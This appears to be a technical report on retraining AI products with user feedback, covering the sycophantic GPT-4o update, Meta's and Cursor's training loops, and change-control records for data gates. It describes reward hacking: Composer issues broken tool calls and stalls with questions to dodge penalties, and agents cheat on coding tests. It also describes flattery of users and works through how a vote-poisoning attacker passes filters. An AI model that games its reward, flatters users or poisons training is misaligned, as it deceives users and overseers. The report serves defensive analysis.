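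A raw agreement rate can make both judges look more reliable than they are, since two judges who each marked 80% of claims as correct at random would still agree on 68% of them. The figure also compares people with a model, so it doesn't show how often two people would agree. But it suggests that an operator may do better to have a model check facts first and people review only the disputed cases. The operational data must not be able to influence that model.

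People may have a clearer advantage when they judge a whole model by talking to it, because they can notice a problem that nobody thought to measure. People at OpenAI noticed such a problem in April 2025, but the company released the model anyway.

### The update that flattered its users

The update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI had tested the changes separately and found each one beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic, or too ready to flatter users and agree with them. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

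One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, and it believes the changes weakened the primary one, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how this can happen without any single signal being faulty. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' votes give them 0.5 and 0.9. If votes have a weight w and the primary signal has the rest:

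honest answer = 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w

flattering answer = 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w

The honest answer scores higher as long as w is below one third. Above that, training favours the flattering answer, even though the primary signal still scores the honest one higher by the same margin. OpenAI has not published the weights it used.

The votes came from ordinary users who liked what they read, not from attackers, so gates that look for bad contributors would have been of little use. These users had no bad record that would have lowered a trust score, none of them needed to vote unusually often, and a thumbs up on a friendly answer was not unusual. A waiting period would have exposed nothing either, since the votes were sincere.

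The offline tests of the finished model generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, which compares versions on live users, people liked the new model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds that users of this version, known internally as HH, were also more likely to return the next day. But the A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy, because it measured the same approval that training had rewarded.

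Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the updated model, HH, too eager to validate users. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the reviewers had identified the problem before release but lacked the power to act on it.

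### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon complained. One jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The change immediately reduced much of the harm. The full rollback started on 28 April and took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the older version back by 29 April and that paying users were due to get it later that day.

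The late March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, though less so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, not all of them in the few days when HH was live.

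In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. That statement described votes as a routine part of training, but the longer account of 2 May described the vote signal as new in this update. Both can be true if OpenAI had used votes in other ways before, but it has not explained the difference.

### The power to stop a release

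OpenAI had to choose between good measurements and what it called the subjective flags of its testers. It chose the measurements, and later called this the wrong decision. In its account of 2 May it promised to:

- approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and block a launch over problems such as deception or personality even if the A/B test looks good
- add tests for sycophancy to the release process
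- give more weight to hands-on testing
- improve its offline tests and A/B tests, and measure better how well models follow its published rules of behaviour
- offer some updates first to volunteers who want to give feedback
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations

The first promise matters most, because a reviewer who can only advise will tend to be overruled when the metrics look good. An absolute veto, however, would let a tester block a release over a harmless change in tone. A workable compromise is to hold the release when a reviewer raises a doubt, until somebody has written and run a test for it. For flattery, this could have been quick. The developer could have collected questions where the pleasing answer is wrong, such as requests to assess bad business plans, and compared the old and new models' responses. Anthropic had already developed a test for sycophancy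 in 2022.

The delay would also have been manageable. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, so holding each for a week would have added five weeks of delay in total.

### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI first published sycophancy scores with GPT-5 in August 2025. On conversations meant to provoke flattery, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 and the reasoning version 0.040, where lower is better. In early live tests, sycophantic answers from the standard model fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grader produced the test results, they may overstate the improvement, for much the same reason that the A/B test failed to detect the problem in April.

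OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, that reduced unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. With that update, OpenAI also introduced new test sets, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot. GPT-4o stayed available until February 2026, when it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy, according to Silberling's *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (2026).

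It is less clear whether reviewers gained independence. In August 2025 OpenAI moved the team of about 14 researchers responsible for ChatGPT's tone into the larger group that trains models after pretraining, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*. This may let the team fix problems earlier, but its members now report to the head of the group whose work they have to question.

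Tests conflicted again in August 2026, when OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default models. The update's system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports that the share of safe answers in simulated conversations about self-harm fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant decline. OpenAI released the model after live tests showed no increase in undesirable answers on this subject, and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed. This decision was better founded than the one in April 2025, because the live test measured the harm itself and not only whether users were pleased. But OpenAI again gave a live result more weight than a warning it could not yet explain. The card covers emotional reliance but has no separate section on sycophancy, so outsiders cannot use it to follow the sycophancy scores that began with GPT-5.

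OpenAI has given people clearer authority to intervene where a model might take dangerous actions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that a model must pass before staff may use it widely, and monitoring that alerts people who can stop the model's work. OpenAI also paused internal work that did not meet the new rules until it complied. These powers apply to internal use of a model, where the concern is cyberattacks and loss of control. A tester who thinks a chatbot has become too agreeable needs a similar power over its release.

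## Two production loops: Meta's chat characters and Cursor's coding agent

A tester who can stop a release also needs time to find out what is wrong, and the length of the retraining cycle limits that time. Meta and Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, have described products they retrain on user traffic. Meta released a new model for its chat characters every three to six weeks, while Cursor can release a new version of its coding agent about every five hours. Neither company reports a test against deliberate poisoning, so their accounts show which gates developers use and which ordinary faults those gates catch, but not how well the gates would resist an attacker.

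### From a chat to the next version

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested seven of them before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight over the following months. The aim was engagement, which the team measured by breadth (how regularly people use the characters) and depth (how much people use them, counting only those who use them at all).

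The gates come in this order:

1. Privacy and safety filters remove conversations that contain identifying details or break safety rules.
2. Diversity sampling groups similar prompts and discards many of the near-duplicates.
3. A cap limits each character to 3% of the conversations, however popular it is.
4. Human annotators compare pairs of answers, mark faults such as needless refusals, and rewrite poor answers.
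5. Meta tests each candidate model on user conversations that it keeps out of training.
6. Red-teamers, people who try to make the model misbehave, examine it before release.
7. A seven-day A/B test compares the new model with the current one, usually with 10% of traffic on each.

The cap limits each character to 3% of the dataset to keep the data varied. It doesn't limit users, so one person could contribute through many characters, and 34 characters at the limit could fill the whole dataset. The amount of data each character can contribute also grows with the dataset. Diversity sampling probably protects better against poisoning, because it would reduce a hundred nearly identical prompts to a few.

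The evaluation conversations in the fifth step are separate from the training data, so they can reveal that a model has memorised its training examples. They are not a trusted holdout, though, because they come from the same users. Meta also tests on internal traffic from its own staff and contractors, which is closer to a trusted holdout.

Nie and colleagues also measured how much disagreement between annotators matters. Three people judged each pair of answers, and the team trained reward models on the results. Training seemed to achieve almost nothing when the models were tested against a single random judgement per pair, with accuracy moving from 59.0% to between 58.9% and 60.2%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to about 71%. Models trained on single judgements did about as well as those trained on unanimous ones. A developer with a limited annotation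 budget should therefore collect repeat judgements for the test set, not the training set, at least for subjective qualities such as how engaging an answer is. Nie and colleagues caution that factual tasks may need stricter agreement in training too.

### Why Meta kept thumbs out of the reward

Meta's team trained small models to predict how users would react to an answer, for example with a thumbs up or by continuing the chat. In a small study, the predictions for these two reactions largely agreed with the annotators' preferences. The team still decided against using them as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

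- Users rarely reward a clarifying question and wait for the final answer, so the thumbs model favoured long answers over questions.
- Many thumbs come at the end of a chat, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the model learned to favour flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies with the activity, for example between romantic role-play and image requests. A model can predict it from the topic without judging the answer.
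- A user who is already pleased may reward a poor answer because of what came before it.

The flattery resembles that of ChatGPT's April 2025 update. The differences in approval rates could lead a chatbot to change the subject. If users approve of 80% of images and 50% of role-play answers, a chatbot could raise its predicted score by offering an image in the middle of a story.

Meta uses predicted reactions only to help rank candidate answers. For each prompt, one of its models writes several candidates, a reward model scores them, and the best one enters the training set if its score exceeds a minimum. An attacker who votes for a falsehood would therefore need one of Meta's models to produce it again and the annotators' reward model to score it well. That should be harder than the MIT attack, in which votes acted on the chatbot directly, but nobody has reported trying it.

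Users can also influence the model through their prompts. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the answers before the reward model scored them, so using emojis could not raise the chatbot's score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team concluded that the chatbot was copying and amplifying the style of the earlier conversation. Meta now cleans the prompts as well as monitoring the rewards. An operator who filters votes but trains on unfiltered conversations is still exposed to this influence.

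### The failure of version 12

Before each release, Meta calculates a win rate, the share of prompts on which the reward model scores the new version's answer higher than the old version's. The table gives this rate on two kinds of traffic, followed by the change in engagement depth in the A/B test.

| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Difference in points | Change in depth |
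|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | 2.5 | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | −5.8 | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | −2.1 | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | 2.8 | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | 27.0 | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | 1.5 | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | 10.8 | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | 5.4 | +5.0% |

Judged on user traffic alone, version 12 looked like the best model Meta had built, but on internal traffic it lost to its predecessor more often than it won. In the A/B test, its depth fell by 2.9% (±2.7 points) and its breadth hardly changed.

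Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on. Reinforcement learning had pushed version 12 towards unusual answers that users liked less than the reward model's scores predicted.

The team then set a ceiling of 65% on the win rate, with 60% as the ideal. It treated unusually good scores and large differences between the two kinds of traffic as reasons to investigate. The paper says that versions 13 to 15 stayed within these limits, but it reports 68.1% for version 14 on user traffic. Version 11, released before the rule existed, was also above the ceiling, and both versions did well with users.

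The difference between the columns separates the failure more clearly. It was 27 points for version 12 and at most 10.8 for any other version. A limit of 20 points would have stopped only version 12, but that limit is chosen in hindsight from a single failure. It still makes sense to compare a score that contributors can influence with one they can't, because poisoned user data might inflate the first without raising the second.

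### The price of delay

Meta's team also measured the value of fresh data. They further trained two copies of one model, one with prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other with prompts from earlier versions. In an A/B test, the copy trained with recent prompts had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth.

This is a rare measurement of the loss that delayed inclusion can cause, but it comes from a single comparison, and Nie and colleagues don't say how old the older prompts were. The benefit also came from matching the prompts to the model being trained, because conversations with the current version show where it does badly, while those with its predecessor may show faults that are already gone. So the loss from a delay depends less on its length than on whether a new version has come out in the meantime.

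The longest gap between Meta's launched versions was 41 days. If Meta had held all conversations for 14 days and then run the seven-day A/B test, it could still have used up to 20 days of conversations with the current version, less the time needed for training. The shortest gap was 19 days, which is shorter than the 21 days the hold and the test would have taken together.

Reward models also become less accurate on newer data. Meta collected annotators' preferences in four batches between September and December 2024. Before a reward model was trained on the newest batch, it judged 56% to 62% of that batch's static comparisons correctly. After training, it judged 72% to 74% correctly. On live conversations, the September model did no better than chance on later batches. Some of that difference may reflect annotation habits specific to one batch, but an operator who screens new data with an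 old reward model may do little better than chance.

### A new checkpoint every five hours

Cursor's agent, Composer, reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains it on live use. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, and adjusts the model's parameters. Cursor then runs the new checkpoint, a saved version of the model, through its evaluation suites and releases it if there is no significant decline. The whole process takes about five hours.

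*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains the mathematical reason for this speed in Tab, Cursor's autocomplete feature. The training method tries actions and makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. Its estimate of how to change the model is valid only if the actions came from that same model. After one update, the old data comes from a slightly different model, so Cursor releases the new checkpoint and collects data again, which took 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab.

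At Composer's pace, data held for more than five hours comes from an earlier version of the model. After a 14-day hold, it would be about 67 checkpoints old. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect older data to make training harder and to raise the risk of pushing a behaviour too far. They didn't measure the loss, and Meta's 10.6% can't be used as an estimate because the products and training methods differ.

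The evaluation suites include CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the typical task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public tests. CursorBench resembles a trusted holdout because customers can't add to it and Cursor updates it as the agent's work gets harder. Like any holdout, it can miss an attack on something it doesn't cover, such as a payment library that Cursor's engineers never use.

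Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe no trust weights, per-user limits or human review of individual examples. Cursor may have such gates without publishing them. Its data terms, as ConductAtlas reproduces them, allow training on people's prompts, code and editor actions if they turn Privacy Mode off. Privacy Mode protects customers who don't want their data used for training, but an attacker can turn it off.

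### What happens when a gate drops data

Cursor's most useful finding for the design of gates came from a mistake. It is easiest to understand from the reward for Tab, which Jackson and colleagues give in simplified form. Tab earns 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one that the user rejects, and gets 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts:

expected reward = 0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

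As Cursor intended, showing a suggestion is better than showing nothing only when p is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) while the number of unwanted ones fell.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls in a fixed format. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. The discarded examples carried no penalty, an unintended effect of what looks like sensible data cleaning, and Composer began to issue broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

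Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns −1. A task with a 20% chance of success then has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A broken call gets 0, so it has a higher expected reward than attempting any task where failure is more likely than success.

This can happen even if training never rewards the broken call. Suppose the agent makes nine real attempts for every broken call on a hard task. Each penalty for a failed attempt makes real attempts less likely, and the broken call becomes more likely because the probabilities must add up to one. If penalties halve the odds of a real attempt three times, the ratio falls from 9:1 to about 1.1:1, and the agent makes a broken call 47% of the time.

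Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures. In the example, a broken call would then score −1, so an honest attempt at −0.6 would again be the better choice.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* mentions a similar case. Some developers exclude from training any attempts that exceed the length limit, and one group found that this made outputs grow too long too quickly. This growth would be expected if exceeding the limit had become a way to avoid a penalty. In small tests, Cursor saw no benefit from excluding the long attempts, and it kept them in.

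Any gate that silently drops data can have this effect if the model's own behaviour can trigger it. For example, if a privacy filter discards every conversation containing a phone number, and an agent that is about to fail asks the user for one, the failure never reaches training. A filter against abusive language could do harm in another way, by deleting the strongest complaints, because people tend to swear when a product disappoints them.

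The risk is smaller for gates that depend on the contributor, because a chatbot can't do much to change an account's age or trust weight. It is also smaller when the developer only trains the model to imitate approved examples, since the model then learns nothing from a dropped example. The problem arises when training penalizes failures and some failures go unpenalized.

An operator can look for it by recording why each example was dropped and plotting the rate of each reason for each model version. If invalid calls rise from 1% to 4% of sessions over a week, the model is learning to make them. If privacy or safety requires the filter, the operator can delete the content and still count the outcome as a failure.

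Quarantine can temporarily have a similar effect. If the anomaly filter holds back all sessions with a strange new failure, the retrained model gets no penalty for that failure until a reviewer releases those sessions. If a product retrains every five hours, a two-day review queue means about ten checkpoints are trained without that evidence.

### What users notice and what they miss

A second fault arose without any filter. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for bad code by writing none. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Meta's thumbs model was biased against such questions. Both biases arose because the reward for a question depended on something other than its usefulness. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. Otherwise, Composer's rate of editing would have fallen sharply.

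Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live use, because a user who wanted working code will complain, whereas in a simulation a model that cheats gets a higher score. In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, live training made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to remain in users' code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

This argument works for faults that users notice, but code with the security flaw from the MIT experiments runs normally. A programmer might accept it, keep it for months and never complain, so it would count as a success on both of Cursor's measures. Live feedback is therefore weak evidence about the kind of damage a targeted attacker would choose.

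### Later accounts of Cursor's pipeline

Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that Cursor was still shipping new versions every few hours. The team was trying to shorten the interval further, but expected to lengthen it later. Users now judge most edits within an hour, but once agents work alone for most of a day, users will judge their work too late for a five-hour cycle.

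Cassano also said that a model must already be good before Cursor trains it on live users. It first learns in simulated coding sessions, where it can attempt one task many times and a bad attempt wastes only computing time. Training in simulation first limits how much of the model's behaviour comes from operational data, but it doesn't limit what a poisoned update could change afterwards.

In the conference talk *Recursive Model Improvement*, Cursor engineer Robinson (2026) described a slower route for explicit feedback. Cursor uses thumbs ratings and comments to classify the agent's weaknesses, which then guide new tests and training tasks. A false complaint that takes this route would have to be turned into a task before it could affect training, and a person or a program may notice at that stage that it makes no sense.

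Robinson also reported that agents cheated on public coding tests by finding the answers in a project's history or online. Small changes to block this altered the scores noticeably. A model can also pass a release gate made of evaluation suites by looking up the answers, without being able to do the work. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company used AI monitoring tools to catch similar tricks during training, such as recovering a deleted function from a leftover cache file.

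SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, according to Verdict. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product is now called Grok Build and keeps the software around the model that made it popular. The descriptions of the five-hour cycle predate the purchase, so the current pipeline may differ.

### Three weeks against five hours

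| | Meta's characters | Cursor's Composer |
|---|---|---|
| Time between versions | 19 to 41 days after launch | About 5 hours |
| Use of reactions | Help to rank candidate answers | Set the reward |
| What people see | Sampled conversations, pairs of answers, the finished model | Test results and monitoring charts, plus their own daily use of the agent |
| Last published gate before full release | Seven-day A/B test | Evaluation suites |
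| How the company found a bad update | A/B test, with a warning in the win rates | Monitoring of live behaviour |

Meta's week-long A/B test alone takes as long as 34 of Cursor's cycles. Cursor runs A/B tests too, but it can't run a week-long test on every checkpoint and keep its pace. Manual data review is just as hard to fit into a cycle. At two minutes per example, one reviewer could check 150 examples in a five-hour cycle, even if collection and training took no time. If 0.1% of the examples were poisoned, the reviewer would have a 14% chance of seeing at least one of them.

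Short cycles help when a fault is obvious, because the fix can go out the same day. Meta's users might have to wait weeks for the next version, unless the company went back to the old one. But short cycles also help attackers. Someone who poisons Composer could see the effect within hours and adjust the next submission, which gives about 34 attempts a week, compared with roughly one a month on Meta's schedule.

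Frequent releases can also hide a gradual decline. If each checkpoint only has to match the one before, a loss of 0.2 percentage points would usually pass as noise, but 34 such losses in a week add up to almost seven points. The operator can catch the decline by also comparing each checkpoint with a fixed version from a week or a month earlier.

Meta and Cursor would have to recover from poisoned data in different ways. Meta's training process starts from the original Llama model and rebuilds much of its dataset from recent traffic, so it could remove the bad examples and train the next version without them. It would also have to remove any remaining answers written by a poisoned version. Cursor changes its existing model a little each time. If the poison entered ten days ago, about 48 checkpoints have been built on top of it, and Cursor would have to return to the last clean one and lose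 or repeat all the training since then. To find that checkpoint, it needs to know which data went into each one.

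## Recording gate decisions in change control

An operator can trace a model back to its data only if someone wrote down what went into each version. This information usually goes in a change-control record, which lists what changed in a system, the evidence for the change, who approved it and how to undo it. Many software teams keep these records for code, but retraining needs them too, because a new batch of votes can change a product's behaviour without anyone editing the code.

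Drug manufacturers have had to keep comparable records for their ingredients since the 1970s. The rules they follow suit ingestion gates well because both deal with outside material that may be bad and is hard to remove once mixed in.

### From drug lots to data batches

When an ingredient arrives at a US drug factory, staff check the containers for wrong labels, damage, broken seals and contamination. *Receipt and storage of untested components, drug product containers, and closures*, as published by CustomsMobile, then requires the factory to keep the ingredient in quarantine until it has been tested and released. Under the regulations reproduced by MediaLab, each lot has a code for recording what happened to it and a status of quarantined, approved or rejected.

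eCFR's *Testing and approval or rejection of components, drug product containers, and closures* requires the factory to confirm the identity of every component and check it against written specifications for purity, strength and quality. The factory must reject any lot that fails, and nobody may use a lot until the quality control unit releases it. That unit also has the authority to review production records and make sure that staff have fully investigated any errors, according to eCFR.

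Most of these steps have a counterpart in retraining:

| Drug factory | Operational data |
|---|---|
| Lot with a code | Batch with an identifier and a hash |
| Check of labels and seals on arrival | Check for missing files, missing dates and altered records |
| Quarantine | Storage that only trial training can read |
| Tests against written specifications | Gates with thresholds set in advance |
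| Release by the quality control unit | Approval by someone who is not responsible for the model's scores |
| Rejection | Exclusion from training, with the reason |
| Test of the finished drug | Holdout replay |

The last row reflects a separate rule in eCFR's *Testing and release for distribution*, which requires the factory to test each finished batch against its final specifications even though it has already tested the ingredients. Retraining needs the same second test because votes that look harmless on their own can still produce a bad model.

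Some of the finer rules also carry over. The number of samples depends partly on the supplier's past quality, so material from a supplier with a good record is checked less but is not exempt. A factory may rely on a supplier's own analysis for most tests if the factory confirms the material's identity and checks the supplier's results from time to time. A developer who buys labels from a contractor could likewise accept the contractor's quality report but relabel a small sample. When a factory samples the top, middle and bottom of a container, it must not mix the samples before testing, because mixing could hide a bad layer, just as an overall accuracy score can hide a failure on one topic.

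The comparison with factories is limited because attackers, unlike ingredients, adapt to the tests. Factories also reject whole lots, while most data gates remove single records and admit the rest. The change-control entry for a data batch therefore has to cover what the gates removed as well as whether the batch passed.

### One batch through the gates

This invented batch shows how the counts and the record fit together. A company retrains its shopping assistant every month on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. In October, 20,000 honest accounts cast 40,000 votes. Another 60 accounts, all run by one attacker, each cast 50 votes for answers recommending a cheap phone charger that tends to overheat.

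| Stage | Hostile votes left | Honest votes left | All votes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 3,000 | 40,000 | 43,000 |
| Cap of 5 votes per account | 300 | 36,000 | 36,300 |
| Trust rule (holds back 70% of hostile votes, 10% of honest ones) | 90 | 32,400 | 32,490 |
| Anomaly filter (catches 30% of hostile votes, 2% of honest ones) | 63 | 31,752 | 31,815 |

The gates stop 98% of the hostile votes, but also about a fifth of the honest ones. The 63 hostile votes that get through are fewer than the roughly 100 that were enough to plant a falsehood in one of the MIT experiments. But 100 is not a safe limit, because fewer might be enough with a different model or falsehood.

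The attacker can also pass 100 easily:

| Attack | Votes after the cap | Votes admitted | Hostile votes in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 accounts, one cycle | 300 | 63 | 63 |
| 180 accounts, one cycle | 900 | 189 | 189 |
| 60 accounts, two cycles, with the first batch kept for the second | 300 per cycle | 63 per cycle | 126 |

The 120 extra accounts in the second row would cost $12 at ten cents each. For the third row, the attacker needs only another month, and neither batch looks worse than the other when the operator examines them separately.

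The figure of 63 comes from multiplying the 300 hostile votes by the two gates' pass rates (300 × 0.3 × 0.7). This assumes that the gates are independent, unless the operator measured the filter on votes that had already passed the trust rule. On its own, the trust rule stops 210 of the 300 votes and the filter stops 90. The number that get through both gates could therefore be anywhere from 0, if the two groups don't overlap, to 90, if the trust rule already stops every vote the filter would.

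An adaptive attacker can make the result worse than any of these figures. An attacker who votes honestly for a few weeks to earn trust, then varies the prompts to get past the filter, might get all 300 votes into training. Only the cap would still limit the attack. An operator should therefore record the count after each gate and treat the multiplied figure as an estimate for attackers who behave like those in past tests.

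### The record for that batch

Before the company releases the new model, a reviewer looks at the filter's rejections and restores 45 of them. They are honest complaints about a kettle that the maker has recalled, and the filter rejected them because they arrived in a sudden burst. The final record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Batch | VOTES-2026-10, thumbs up and down on shopping answers |
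| Hash | SHA-256, calculated from the hashes of the admitted votes: 9f3a61… |
| Sources and dates | 20,060 accounts, web and phone apps, 1 to 31 October 2026. Batch closed 14 November |
| Gate versions and thresholds | Cap v3: 5 votes per account. Trust rule v7: hold accounts below 0.4. Anomaly filter v12: reject scores above 0.98. Delay v2: 14 days |
| Votes collected | 43,000 |
| Votes kept out | Over the cap: 6,700. Low trust: 3,810. Anomaly filter: 630 |
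| Votes admitted | 31,860 |
| Largest group for one answer | 70 votes for one phone charger (September: 4) |
| Holdout replay, old model and trial model | All 5,000 cases: 94.6%, 94.7%. Refunds (500): 97.0%, 96.8%. Product safety (300): 96.0%, 96.3%. Brand comparisons (200): 93.0%, 92.5% |
| Random check | 100 admitted votes, none suspicious |
| Overrides | 45 votes restored after the filter rejected them. Reason: genuine product recall, confirmed with the maker's notice |
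| Reviewer and decision | A. Novak, data quality. Release, 17 November 2026 |
| Resulting model | Assistant 4.12 |
| Rollback point | Assistant 4.11 and dataset version 31, which has no October votes |

The number 63 does not appear in it because the company doesn't know which votes are hostile and can only count all votes. The random check had about an 18% chance of including a hostile vote. Holdout replay found nothing either, because none of the product safety questions concerned chargers.

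The best clue among the admitted votes is the group of 70, up from 4 the month before. A sale on the charger could also have caused the increase, but a reviewer who asked would have found that 63 of the 70 votes came from the attacker's accounts. The record therefore needs this count for every batch, with the totals carried forward.

The attack is even easier to see in the votes the gates removed. Of the 6,700 votes over the cap, 2,700 came from 60 accounts that had each cast exactly 50 votes. A company that records only what it admitted would lose this evidence, so the record should link to a separate list of removed votes that gives the account and reason for each.

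The hash lets the company check that nobody has altered the admitted data since the reviewer approved it. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies, recommends this kind of check at the start of every training run. If the check fails, the team should abort the run and audit the whole database. The guidance also recommends storing each lasting change to a data item as a new entry, digitally signed by the person who made it. In this example, the reviewer would sign the restoration of the 45 votes, and a valid signature would show who approved the data but not whether the approval was right.

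The rollback entry lists a dataset as well as a model. If engineers restored version 4.11 but left the October votes in the training pool, the model trained in the next cycle would learn to recommend the charger again.

A company that retrains every few hours can't have someone write all this by hand. Software can fill in most of the fields, and people can approve the rules in advance instead of approving every batch. *Machine learning principles*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), suggests a trigger for human review in such systems when a measurement differs from the previous version's by more than a set amount. In the example, a trigger on the largest group of similar votes would have gone off, but one on overall accuracy would not.

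Access to the record also needs limits, because an attacker who reads it learns that the gate allows at most five votes per account and accepts a trust score of 0.4.

### From the batch record to the hazard log

Companies whose products can injure people often keep a hazard log, a running list of the ways a system could cause harm, what might lead to each and what the company does to prevent it. The batch record supplies evidence for that list. An entry for the shopping assistant could read:

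| Hazard log field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The assistant recommends an unsafe product |
| Possible cause | Coordinated votes that enter retraining |
| Controls | Vote cap, trust rule, anomaly filter, 14-day delay, holdout replay, reviewer |
| Evidence | Batch record VOTES-2026-10 and the latest test with planted votes |
| Remaining weakness | In the planted test, 63 of 3,000 votes passed. The holdout has no questions about chargers |
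| Next action and owner | Add 60 charger questions to the holdout. Owner: product safety team |

The company would run the planted test itself by putting harmless marked votes through a copy of the gates. It can count these votes because it knows which ones it planted. The line on the remaining weakness is the most useful in the entry, because a safety engineer can learn very little from "we have a filter" about how often the filter fails.

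Suppose a customer reports that the recommended charger caught fire. The investigator looks up which model gave the answer, finds version 4.12, and traces it to the October batch and the 70 votes. From the votes, the investigator can identify the accounts that cast them and any other batches those accounts contributed to. Drug makers have to trace problems in the same way. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements* states that a manufacturer must keep its investigation of how a problem affected related batches and make it available to inspectors.

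After the incident, the company has to update the hazard log, because it can no longer call the controls adequate. It also has to review every earlier batch that passed the same gate versions. Finding those batches is quick if each record lists the gate versions. Otherwise the company has to work out which filter was running in October, which is very slow.

### Changing a gate is a change of its own

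Suppose the team raises the cap from 5 votes to 8 to get more data. With the same 60 accounts and pass rates, 480 hostile votes would get past the cap and about 101 would reach training, up from 63. If the team also relaxed the trust rule to hold back 50% of hostile votes instead of 70%, 168 would reach training. Both changes look like routine tuning, and neither would appear in a list of changes to the model.

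A threshold change therefore needs its own record and approval, separate from those of any batch. Otherwise a team whose batch fails can loosen the threshold until it passes. Under the drug rules in eCFR's *Reprocessing*, a factory that wants to rework a failed batch needs written procedures and the approval of its quality control unit. An operator who cleans up a failed data batch and resubmits it should likewise get approval and keep the record of the first failure.

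ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers who follow it to assess the security risks whenever they introduce or update a setting, at any stage of a system's life. A cap on votes is plainly a setting that affects security, so the requirement covers changes to it, although the standard doesn't mention gate thresholds.

A sensible procedure for a threshold change would be:

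1. Write down the current value, the proposed value and the reason.
2. Run several old batches through both versions and count which votes change status, including honest votes about known rare events.
3. Run planted votes through both versions and compare how many get past.
4. Train a trial model on one batch under each version and compare them on the trusted holdout.
5. Have someone outside the team that wants the change approve it.
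6. Give the gate a new version number and keep the old one ready to restore.

The operator should avoid changing a gate in the same cycle as a large change to the model or its data. If version 4.13 had a new cap, a new filter and a new source of votes, nobody could easily tell which one caused a fault.

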